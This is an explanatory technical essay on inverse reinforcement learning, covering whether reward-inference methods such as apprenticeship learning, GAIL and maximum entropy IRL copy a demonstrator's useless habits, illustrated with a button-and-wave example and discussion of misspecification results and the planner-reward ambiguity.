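In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the algorithm as imitation. On his reading, the weights act as a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups. In each round, the classifier learns to distinguish the human from every policy found so far, and the learner then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the human. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function, but it picks out differences from the human whether or not they are related to success.

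He concludes that the method can never outperform the expert and will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. A quirk is linearly measurable if it changes a weighted sum of the features, as do the wave count in the free-hand example and the delay in the original example. The method may not reproduce other quirks. For example, the mixture that waves forever in 10% of episodes matches the demonstrator's average number of waves but never waves exactly once in an episode.

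Abbeel and Ng, however, say that their learner performs comparably to the expert "or better". Which of them is right depends on which policy an engineer keeps. Christiano's claim holds for a policy that matches the expert's totals exactly, but not for every policy on the list, which in the button example includes one that presses the button immediately. Choosing that policy requires a human tester who knows that the button is what matters.

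### When the learner can't copy the movement

Christiano also considers a learner that can't reproduce everything the human does. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may learn to label anyone who collects a star as human. A learner trained to collect stars may then score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human.

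The outcome is better in the earlier example of techniques X and Y, which comes from a comment under a post by Rohin Shah, *Why use IRL instead of behavioral cloning*. The demonstrator uses each technique half the time, and the learner settles for X because it can't reproduce Y.

Both outcomes can occur in the same run of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Suppose X and Y have one feature each, there is no discounting, and the starting policy uses neither technique. The demonstrator's total is 0.5 for each feature, so the first weights are equal, at about 0.71 each. The learner can't get any reward from Y, so it uses X every time, as predicted in the comment.

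The algorithm then compares the demonstrator with both policies, one that uses X too little and one that uses it too much. Only a reward for Y can put the demonstrator ahead of both, so the new weights are 0 for X and 1 for Y. Every policy available to the learner earns nothing under this reward, so the learner has no reason to use X either, as in Christiano's example, where the star plays the role of Y.

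The good outcome therefore depends on training the learner with a reward that still gives weight to what the learner can do. If the reward keeps changing to separate the learner from the demonstrator, its weight moves to whatever the learner fails to copy. Going back to an earlier policy can help. In the star game, the closest available match to the human is a policy with a full score and no stars. With X and Y, however, the closest match uses X only half the time.

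The number of training rounds can matter a lot when the expert makes a useless movement. Suppose a one-armed robot learns from a person who presses a button with one hand and waves with the other, and the robot's arm can press but not wave. After one round of training on a reward for both actions, the robot presses the button. Further rounds would shift the whole reward to waving and leave the robot no reason to press.

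Christiano proposes that the human look at what the classifier has learned and then change the demonstration, for example by no longer collecting stars. This removes the incidental act before the learner can copy it. He expects this approach to be harder when humans and machines do a task very differently. He suggests that an AI assistant could carry out the human's instructions so that the demonstration looks less distinctively human.

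### Matching every state and action

Abbeel and Ng mention an extreme case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, so the reward can take any form. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. In the button example, these separate counts distinguish policies that have the same press and wave totals.

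| Policy | First wave | Later waves | Press without a wave | Press after a wave | All presses | All waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Press at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Press at once in 90% of episodes, wave forever in 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Press or wave with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The 90% mixture matches the demonstrator only in the last two columns. No two policies whose choices depend only on the current state have the same occupancy measure. A learner that matches all four separate counts must therefore wave once and then press.

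Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that one form of IRL leads to exactly this kind of copying. They work with a cost function c, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and write the IRL problem as:

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of [−H(π) + the expected cost of π] − the expected cost of the expert

This objective favours a cost function under which the expert does well and the best competing policy does badly. H(π) is a bonus for acting randomly. It comes from maximum entropy IRL, which treats behaviour as exponentially more likely the more reward it earns. The regulariser, ψ, penalises some cost functions more than others.

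If ψ is constant, the method does not favour any cost function over another. Ho and Ermon show that reinforcement learning on the recovered cost, with the same randomness bonus, then returns a policy with the expert's exact occupancy measure. Since only one policy has that occupancy measure, inferring a reward and optimising it reproduces the expert's own policy.

Their proof starts with a different problem, finding the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. Each state-action pair adds a constraint. A standard method is to set a penalty for breaking each constraint and adjust the penalties until the best policy satisfies all of them. These penalties are the costs that IRL recovers. If the learner waves less often than the demonstrator, the adjustment lowers the cost of waving until the two rates agree.

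The result covers occasional slips as well as habits. If a demonstrator waves first in one episode out of fifty, the learner waves first at the same rate. If the demonstrator always waves, the learner can only approach that rate, because with finite costs the bonus for randomness leaves it some chance of acting differently.

The theorem is a strong objection to the idea that IRL avoids copying simply because it uses a reward. It applies only when the researcher knows the expert's occupancy measure exactly, allows any cost function, and trains the learner in the same environment with the same bonus for randomness. A method can drop a useless movement only when at least one of these conditions fails.

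### How a regulariser loosens the match

Exact matching isn't practical in a large environment. As Ho and Ermon point out, a limited set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs with a count of zero, and an exact match would forbid the learner from ever trying them. With a regulariser, IRL followed by reinforcement learning instead finds the policy that minimises:

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ(π) − ρE)

Here ρ(π) and ρE are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, and ψ*, which is derived from ψ, measures the difference between them. Choosing which rewards to allow therefore also determines which differences from the expert count.

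For instance, if ψ allows only rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, with a limit on the size of the weights, the result is a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with a bonus for randomness. A movement that doesn't affect the features can't affect any allowed reward, so the learner isn't penalized for leaving it out. Ho and Ermon consider the restriction on rewards a weakness because they want to imitate the expert, and a narrow set of rewards may not explain what the expert does. The same restriction could help someone trying to remove useless movements, if the features happen not to depend on those movements.

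Restricting the signs of the weights can remove a movement even when a feature measures it. Ho and Ermon describe a family of algorithms, based on work by Syed and Schapire, that allows only non-negative weights on the cost features and minimises the learner's worst-case cost relative to the expert's. Suppose the engineer treats a wave as a cost and a press as a benefit. A learner that presses at once beats the demonstrator by 1 on waves and by 0.1 on presses, so the method chooses this behaviour over matching the demonstrator. If the engineer treats waves as a benefit, any gain on presses brings a loss on waves, so the safest choice is to match the demonstrator. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the engineer's assumption about waves.

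Ho and Ermon designed their own regulariser to imitate the expert more closely. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternately trains two neural networks. A discriminator learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the learner adjusts its policy to make the pairs harder to tell apart. With a perfect discriminator, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance that is zero only when they are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) derives the same objective from IRL with an unrestricted set of cost functions.

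In the button example, this distance gives the worst possible score to the efficient learner, which presses the button at once. That learner has no state-action pair in common with the demonstrator, so a perfect discriminator can always tell them apart. A learner that waves forever never presses the button, but it gets a better score because it shares the demonstrator's first wave.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts trained by reinforcement learning on the true cost function. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Two methods restricted to weighted sums of features did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged walker.

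These results show that GAIL imitates well. The Ant result also shows that using a short list of features to filter out an expert's quirks can remove the skill too. The experiments don't test whether GAIL drops useless movements, because the experts had learned from the true cost and GAIL was scored on how close it came to them.

Some researchers don't count GAIL as full IRL. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL doesn't recover a reward function. An engineer who suspects that the learner has copied a useless movement, such as waving, therefore can't check a recovered reward function to see whether it rewards that movement.

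### Matching states without actions

Some methods compare only the states that the learner and the expert visit. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) splits the occupancy measure into two factors:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × ν(s)

The first factor is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the second is the discounted number of visits to s. A learner that matches only the visits can choose different actions from the expert's, as long as they lead to the same states equally often.

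As with state-only rewards, a wave with the free hand doesn't change the statistics, so the learner can drop it. The wave that takes a time step is harder to drop. If the state records whether the demonstrator has waved, their discounted visits are 1 to the "not yet waved" state and 0.9 to the "waved" state. A learner that presses immediately never visits the "waved" state, so it fails to match these visits.

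The demonstrator spends 1.9 discounted steps in the unfinished state, while pressing immediately would take 1. If the state records only whether the task is finished, the learner must copy this delay to match the demonstrator's statistics, but it can stand still instead of waving if the task allows it.

Even when the state records whether the agent has waved, matching state visits doesn't fully determine the policy. A learner could wave first in half of the episodes and, after each wave, wave again with probability 5/9. Its discounted visits to "not yet waved" and "waved" would still match the expert's, at 1 and 0.9. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) rules this out by matching pairs of consecutive states. The expert never goes directly from "not yet waved" to "finished", so a learner that matches the pairs can't either. In this task each action leads to a different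 next state, so matching the pairs also determines the actions.

In *Adaptive and Efficient Models for Intent Recognition*, Gupta (2021) recovers a reward with f-IRL, a state-matching method that adjusts a reward function until a learner trained on it visits states in the same proportions as the demonstrator. In one test, Gupta used a reward learned from a healthy Ant to train an Ant with only two working legs. The disabled Ant learned to crawl forward with a very different gait, using its disabled legs as supports. A reward based on states can therefore allow a different way of moving. But the disabled Ant couldn't have used the original gait, so the test doesn't show whether a learner would give up a useless movement it could still make.

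## Random slips, steady habits and the model of human error

A learner that matches the demonstrator's statistics reproduces both slips and habits as often as they occur in the demonstrations. To treat them differently, a method needs an assumption about how people fall short of their goals. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and that their mistakes are random. This lets IRL drop a useless movement that the demonstrator rarely makes. But if the demonstrator makes the movement most of the time, IRL infers that the demonstrator wants to make it.

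### Two models of a noisy demonstrator

Many different mixtures of policies can match a demonstrator's feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among them. They take the distribution over behaviour that matches the totals and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it contains no preference the totals don't require. In a task without chance events, a path ζ (a complete sequence of states and actions) then has the probability:

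P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(ζ) lists the path's undiscounted feature totals and θ lists the reward weights, so θ · f(ζ) is the path's total reward. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all possible paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a path's odds by e, about 2.72.

The method looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It maximises L(θ), the average of log P(ζ) over the demonstrated paths, by following the gradient:

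∇L(θ) = (the demonstrator's average feature totals) − (the totals the model predicts)

Fitting stops when the two sets of totals agree. In tasks without chance events, L has no local peaks lower than its maximum, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best fit.

When the task involves chance, the original formula needs an approximation. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the randomness of whole paths favours actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two versions are equivalent in the button example because nothing there happens by chance.

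The Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, describes one choice at a time:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a))

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost never errs.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example where the two models give different probabilities. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin on the same road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

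This difference can lead to inferring a preference the driver doesn't have. A driver who splits trips equally among the three routes takes the shared road two thirds of the time. A Boltzmann fit with β = 1 would match this by making the shared road's value ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the separate road's.

### Fitting a demonstrator who sometimes waves

Suppose there are only two possible paths in the button example, waving once and then pressing, or pressing at once. Let w be the net value of waving, meaning the reward of the first path minus the reward of the second. Maximum entropy IRL then predicts:

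P(wave) = exp(w) / (1 + exp(w))

The gradient is p − P(wave), where p is the share of demonstrations that contain a wave and P(wave) is the share the model predicts. The fit therefore stops when the two are equal, at w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a demonstrator waves 90% of the time and the fit starts at w = 0, the model initially predicts waves in half of the episodes. The gradient there is 0.4, so w rises until it reaches ln 9, about 2.2. If the demonstrator waves only 10% of the time, w falls to about −2.2.

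A learner that follows the maximum entropy policy for this reward copies the demonstrator's rate exactly. Engineers often prefer hard optimisation, in which the learner always takes the path with the highest reward. Ho and Ermon's result about exact copying doesn't cover this case, because the learner trains without the bonus for randomness.

| Demonstrations with a wave | Fitted net value of waving | Maximum entropy policy waves | Hard optimisation waves |
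|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.9 | 2% of the time | Never |
| 10% | −2.2 | 10% | Never |
| 49% | −0.04 | 49% | Never |
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | Always |
| 90% | 2.2 | 90% | Always |

Hard optimisation removes the rare slip completely, as IRL's advocates promise. But it also makes habits more frequent. If the expert waves 90% of the time, the learner waves every time.

This filtering doesn't require a reward. Behavioural cloning also estimates how often the demonstrator waves. If a cloned learner always takes the most common action, it never waves after training on the 10% demonstrator and always waves after training on the 90% one. In this small task, the slip disappears because the learner picks the most common action.

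A learner can also fall between the two columns. Halving the bonus for randomness squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1, and the learner waves 98.8% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same effect in language models trained on people's ratings. If a systematic shift in the raters' judgements changes the learned reward difference between two responses by Δr, training multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.5, a Δr of 2.2 would multiply the odds by about 81.

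If every demonstration contains a wave, no finite w fits best, because increasing w always makes the data slightly more probable. In practice, a penalty or limit on the weights keeps w finite. Ziebart and colleagues used a training procedure with a similar effect.

With more than two paths, hard optimisation can choose the direct path even if the demonstrator takes it in fewer than half of episodes. Suppose a demonstrator presses immediately in 40% of episodes, waves the left hand first in 30% and waves the right hand first in 30%. Pressing immediately is the most common path, so a fit with a weight for each path gives it the highest reward. Useless movements are therefore easier to remove when they vary than when the demonstrator always makes the same one.

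### Known costs and missing features

Adding a known penalty for each extra step does not stop the learner from copying the habit if the method can still choose the weight on waving, because that weight rises to offset the penalty. For the 90% demonstrator, the net value of waving has to be 2.2, so the weight is 2.3 when the penalty is 0.1 and 7.2 when it is 5. In both cases, the learner behaves exactly as it would without the penalty.

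When the cost of waving is known, fitting the model to rare slips can even produce a bonus for waving. With a cost of 3 and no taste for waving, the model predicts waves in about 5% of episodes. If the demonstrator waves in 10%, the fit adds a bonus of 0.8 for waving to the recovered reward. The net value of waving is still −2.2, so hard optimisation still never produces a wave.

The known cost helps only if no free weight can cancel it. If the engineer fixes the cost at 0.1 and removes the weight on waving, pressing immediately has the higher reward, regardless of the demonstrations. A policy that always maximises reward then never waves. The maximum entropy policy still waves 47.5% of the time, because a cost of 0.1 is small compared with the randomness the model assumes.

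Leaving the wave out of the features doesn't help if they still include its effects. If duration is the only feature and its weight is unconstrained, fitting the 90% demonstrator gives each extra step a reward of 2.2, so the learner will waste a step in any way the task allows.

If no feature distinguishes the two paths, their rewards are equal, so hard optimisation again results in a tie and the maximum entropy policy waves half the time. That is less often than the demonstrator who waves 90% of the time, but five times as often as the one who waves 10% of the time.

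### The alternatives that the model includes

The fitted value of 2.2 depends on the assumption that the demonstrator could wave at most once. Suppose the model also includes a path with two waves and applies the same weight to each wave. The 90% demonstrator still averages 0.9 waves per episode. If all three paths were equally likely, the average would be 1, so matching 0.9 requires a slight penalty on waving, with a weight of −0.15. If the demonstrator could wave any number of times, the weight would fall to −0.75.

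With hard optimisation, the agent presses immediately under either reward. The same demonstrations are now evidence against waving, because the demonstrator never waved twice. The same happens with a demonstrator who waves exactly once in every episode. If any number of waves is allowed, the weight on waving is then ln(1/2), about −0.69.

This is a fortunate result of using a crude reward. If the reward has separate weights for the first wave and later ones, the first wave regains its value of 2.2, and later waves get an ever larger penalty. An engineer who adds this detail to describe the demonstrator more accurately also allows the reward to represent the habit.

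### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL on GPS data they recorded from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and used a map with over 300,000 road segments. The reward's 22 features counted the miles driven on each kind of road and the turns of each kind.

The researchers trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips. They then gave it the start and destination of each of the other 7,403 trips and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took.

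| Model | Average share of the distance that matched | Trips with at least 90% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann-style action model | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy IRL predicted the drivers' choices better than any of the other models, and the differences were statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the method works on imperfect human behaviour at a realistic scale.

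The score is weak evidence about useless movements, since it measures agreement with what the drivers did. If most drivers stuck to main roads out of habit, a model that learned the habit would score higher than one that found better routes. The fitted model adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. The drivers may have had a good reason to avoid such routes, or they may just have preferred the roads they knew, and the routes and the score would be the same in either case.

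The features also limited which habits the model could learn. They described kinds of roads and turns, so a detour past a particular café could hardly affect the weights. All 25 drivers shared one set of weights, and the predictions used only the most likely route. These choices help filter out one driver's occasional detour, but they don't remove a tendency that most drivers share.

Before fitting the model, the researchers also discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They did not report how many fell into each group. This step removes the kind of loop a driver makes when circling the block before parking. They then fitted the model only to a set of "reasonably good paths", partly to limit loops. Some of the most obvious useless movements therefore never reached the IRL method, and the test trips had been through the same filter.

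### Which errors the model tolerates

Under the true reward in the original button example, waving first is worth 0.1 less than pressing at once, so a Boltzmann demonstrator waves first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.1β)). This probability is 10% at β = 22 and stays below 50% for every positive β, so the model can fit a demonstrator who waves first 90% of the time only with a different reward.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a theorem about this dividing line. They asked how a demonstrator can differ from the model that an IRL method assumes without making the recovered reward wrong. They assumed unlimited data and used two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the recovered reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

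| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if the optimal policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal demonstrator | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the best actions remain the most likely ones in every state | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

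The Boltzmann model therefore gives the right optimal policies for a demonstrator who slips at random, even if the slips don't follow the Boltzmann formula, such as one who makes the best choice 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A demonstrator who usually waves first violates the condition, because the most likely action in the first state is not the best one.

A wrong β does no harm because it only rescales the reward. If the method assumes β = 2 instead of 1, the fitted net value of waving for the 90% demonstrator is 1.1 instead of 2.2. The sign stays the same, so changing β for all demonstrations can't remove a habit from the fitted reward.

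The stronger standard is harder to meet. The Boltzmann model assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Suppose a demonstrator slips in 10% of two-way choices regardless of the stakes. With β = 1, the fit assigns every slip a reward loss of 2.2, whether it wastes a second or breaks the machine. The fitted reward still identifies the best policy, but it can't be used to determine which of two imperfect policies is worse.

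In maximum causal entropy models, the most common action need not be the best one, even without a habit. In the earlier example of three routes from A to B, if the two routes that share a road each earn 0.5 less than the separate route, the modelled driver still takes the shared road 55% of the time, because two routes lead on from it. A maximum causal entropy fit accounts for the number of routes, whereas a Boltzmann fit to the same driver would assign the shared road a higher value than the separate route.

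These guarantees also assume that the method uses the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that, under each of the three standard models, any error in either can lead to a reward whose optimal policies are not exactly the right ones. They suggest that small errors would presumably have small effects, but leave the question open.

### How large the damage can be

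In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They found that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which they call very large.

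A small error in the discount factor can matter a lot when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose a wave has a reward of 900 and the press that follows has a reward of −999. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sequence is worth 900 − 899.1 = 0.9. With 0.91, it is worth −9.09. The theorem allows reward functions with such large cancelling values, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling them out might avoid the problem, provided the true reward isn't ruled out as well.

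They also showed that, for a very broad class of models including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, even an arbitrarily small change in the demonstrator's behaviour can stop the inferred reward from being reasonably accurate. In the button example, the problem arises when the demonstrator waves about half the time. Demonstrators who wave 49.9% and 50.1% of the time are almost indistinguishable, but the fitted rewards favour opposite choices. At 90% the estimate is much more stable, since a change of one percentage point moves the net value only from 2.2 to 2.3. The theorem describes the worst case across all rewards and doesn't show how often it occurs.

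Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They also prove that, in the worst case, a demonstrator in a task with continuous actions can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But their construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

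Their positive result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × (average error of the human model)

The error of the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the demonstrator's real ones. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount as the reward parameters change.

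A mechanical habit doesn't satisfy this assumption. If the demonstrator waves 90% of the time whatever the reward is, the probability of waving doesn't change with the reward parameters, so its logarithm is flat and the bound doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when the assumption fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

They tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward in three small gridworlds, with simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too little about later rewards. They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, with the pad's position as the unknown reward parameter. In both settings, a small error in the human model led to a small error in the reward.

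For the test with real people, the researchers collected games from 10 players and trained a cloned policy on them to model human play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A method that assumes near-optimal play would tend to infer from these crashes that the pad was closer to the middle than it was, and so treat the players' mistake as part of their goal. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the cloned policy, the error in the estimated pad position fell.

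The error fell gradually, which is encouraging because there was no sign that a small modelling error ruins the result. But the error had to be small at the end, because by then the assumed model was identical to the policy that stood in for the humans. The simulated biases also differ from a wave because they are errors of judgement that affect how someone pursues a goal, and they change when the goal changes.

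Hong and colleagues measure error as the distance between two lists of reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders, and huge when they rank them identically. They also object that the analysis assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues themselves list both points as future work.

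For a steady habit, though, the two sides' results are compatible. The optimistic bound guarantees a small reward error only if the model of the demonstrator is nearly right, and a model that treats a 90% habit as random error is far from right. More recent work supports this. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls reward inference highly brittle to errors in the behaviour model, citing both groups. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, and finds that the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs. A learner can therefore perform as imperfectly as the expert even when the inference goes well.

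### When the fit hides the problem

A wrong error model can fit the behaviour perfectly, so an engineer can't rely on a poor fit to reveal it. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), every policy that gives each action a positive probability has a maximum entropy reward that explains it. If the behaviour came from some other process, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's own. In the button example, the fit reproduces a wave rate of 90% as exactly as a rate of 10%.

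Giving each demonstrator a separate β can help when only some of them have the habit. Suppose one skilled demonstrator presses at once and has a β of 5, while the others always wave and have a β of 0.1. At w = 0, each demonstrator's influence on the fitted net value of waving is proportional to their β. It takes 50 wavers to balance the skilled demonstrator, so the fitted value is negative with 49 wavers and positive with 51.

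A large enough group of unskilled demonstrators can therefore outweigh a skilled one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* explains that maximum likelihood tends to give more reward to whatever appears often in the data, even if it isn't optimal. The paper proves that a maximum entropy method with a separate β for each demonstrator can still have a fixed error even when some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal.

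*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a fixed β treats departures from the reward as uniform noise rather than systematic bias. It proposes adjusting β so that less reliable judgements count for less. The paper tests this on people's comparisons of language model outputs, but suggests that it could extend to demonstrations. For the waving demonstrator, someone or something would first have to flag the wave as unreliable.

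In the Boltzmann model, each mistake is independent of the last, so a demonstrator who waves by accident in 10% of episodes has only a one in 10 billion chance of waving in ten episodes in a row. Another approach is to model habits directly. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assign probabilities to whole policies, so that one odd choice makes the same choice more likely later. Their model predicted people's behaviour as well as imitation-based models did, with far less data. However, they used it to predict and work with people, not to infer what people want.

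Irrational behaviour can help a learner that has a correct model of it. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, for some kinds and amounts of irrationality, such a learner infers the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. In one example, a short-sighted person behaves differently under different rewards, while a rational person behaves the same way under all of them. A wave that the demonstrator makes under every reward gives no information about the reward, so a learner with the correct model would ignore it.

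## Whether behaviour alone can show that a movement is useless

A learner with the correct model of the demonstrator's errors could ignore the wave, but demonstrations alone can't supply that model. More demonstrations would show more precisely what the demonstrator does, but not whether the demonstrator values the wave. To infer that, the learner also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's goals lead to actions.

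### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into two parts. The reward, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including the person's reasoning, biases and limits. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy π when

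p(R) = π

The argument gives the learner the full policy, π, and a complete description of how the environment works, so it can predict every action and more observation would add nothing. Even then, every possible reward is compatible with π under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

The demonstrator who waves once and then presses the button fits all six of these pairs:

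| Planner | Reward | What the wave is | What a learner does with this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for pressing, 0.5 for a first wave | A valued ritual | Waves once, then presses |
| Rational, but always waves before starting | 1 for pressing | A habit | Presses at once |
| Rational, but believes the button needs a wave first | 1 for a press that works | A mistake about the button | Presses at once |
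| Ignores the reward, waves and then presses | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each demonstrated action, 0 for the others | As good as the press | Waves once, then presses |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the first wave and for the press after it, 0 for a press without a wave and for later waves | As bad as the press after it | Presses at once, because that costs nothing and a first wave costs 1 |

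Most people would consider only the first three. The other three are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, which reproduce the behaviour but don't describe the person sensibly. More demonstrations at this button can't help us choose among the six, because all of them predict the same two actions.

This ambiguity is worse than the one in the feasible reward set, where the demonstrator was optimal and only the reward was unknown. Watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments can narrow that set to rewards that differ only in scale. When the planner is also unknown, new environments don't necessarily help. Suppose someone shows the demonstrator that the button works without a wave, and the demonstrator stops waving. A false belief is the more natural explanation for the earlier waving, but the demonstrator could also have enjoyed waving until that moment and then lost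 the taste for it. To rule out the second explanation, the learner has to assume that seeing a button work changes people's beliefs but not their tastes.

In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. Reading the procedure in Alice's head might show which one she has, if anyone knew what its parts stood for. In practice people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting this already requires many assumptions about how people work.

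### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. This would plausibly favour the intended pair, because across thousands of tasks, "wants the job done, and waves before starting" is a far shorter description of the demonstrator than a list of every action.

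However, a degenerate planner can contain the whole short program for the intended planner and reward, and run it to find the next action. Pairing this planner with a reward of zero makes the total only a few lines longer than the intended program. All three degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any compatible pair can be, provided the programming language can briefly express basic operations such as taking a maximum or changing a sign.

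An explanation with every sign reversed is just as simple. If a planner that maximises R explains the behaviour, so does a planner that minimises −R. If R gives 1 for every press, with or without a wave, then −R gives −1, and a learner that maximises −R will wave forever to avoid pressing the button.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and people sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. These arguments support the conjecture but don't prove it, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity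 isn't enough to identify the reasonable pair, because it doesn't distinguish a reward from its negative.

Measuring the simplicity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't make the idea work. The simplest reward is zero everywhere, so the planner has to account for all of the behaviour. One of the simplest planners takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which means the behaviour is determined entirely by the reward. Ordinary IRL is closer to the second case. It fixes a simple planner in advance, either optimal or Boltzmann, and the reward has to account for whatever the planner doesn't, including a steady wave.

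In practice, IRL is always run with assumptions, and people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An engineer could supply one directly by ruling that waves have no value, and the wave would then have to be attributed to the planner. That works, but the engineer has then told the learner which movement is useless, and the appeal of IRL was that the learner would infer this itself.

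### Unlimited data and the error model

Christiano calls this difficulty the "easy goal inference problem". Suppose a researcher has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable representation of roughly what the person wants. The problem is "easy" only in that it removes every limit on data and computation, and Christiano considers it wide open.

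He argues that the usual way of improving a model stops working here. Machine-learning researchers prefer the model that predicts better, but a perfectly accurate model of the waving demonstrator would wave too. A learner can do better than the demonstrator only with a model of the person's mistakes, so he calls the error model "the main affair". Researchers can't choose the error model by how well it predicts either, as the first three rows of the table show.

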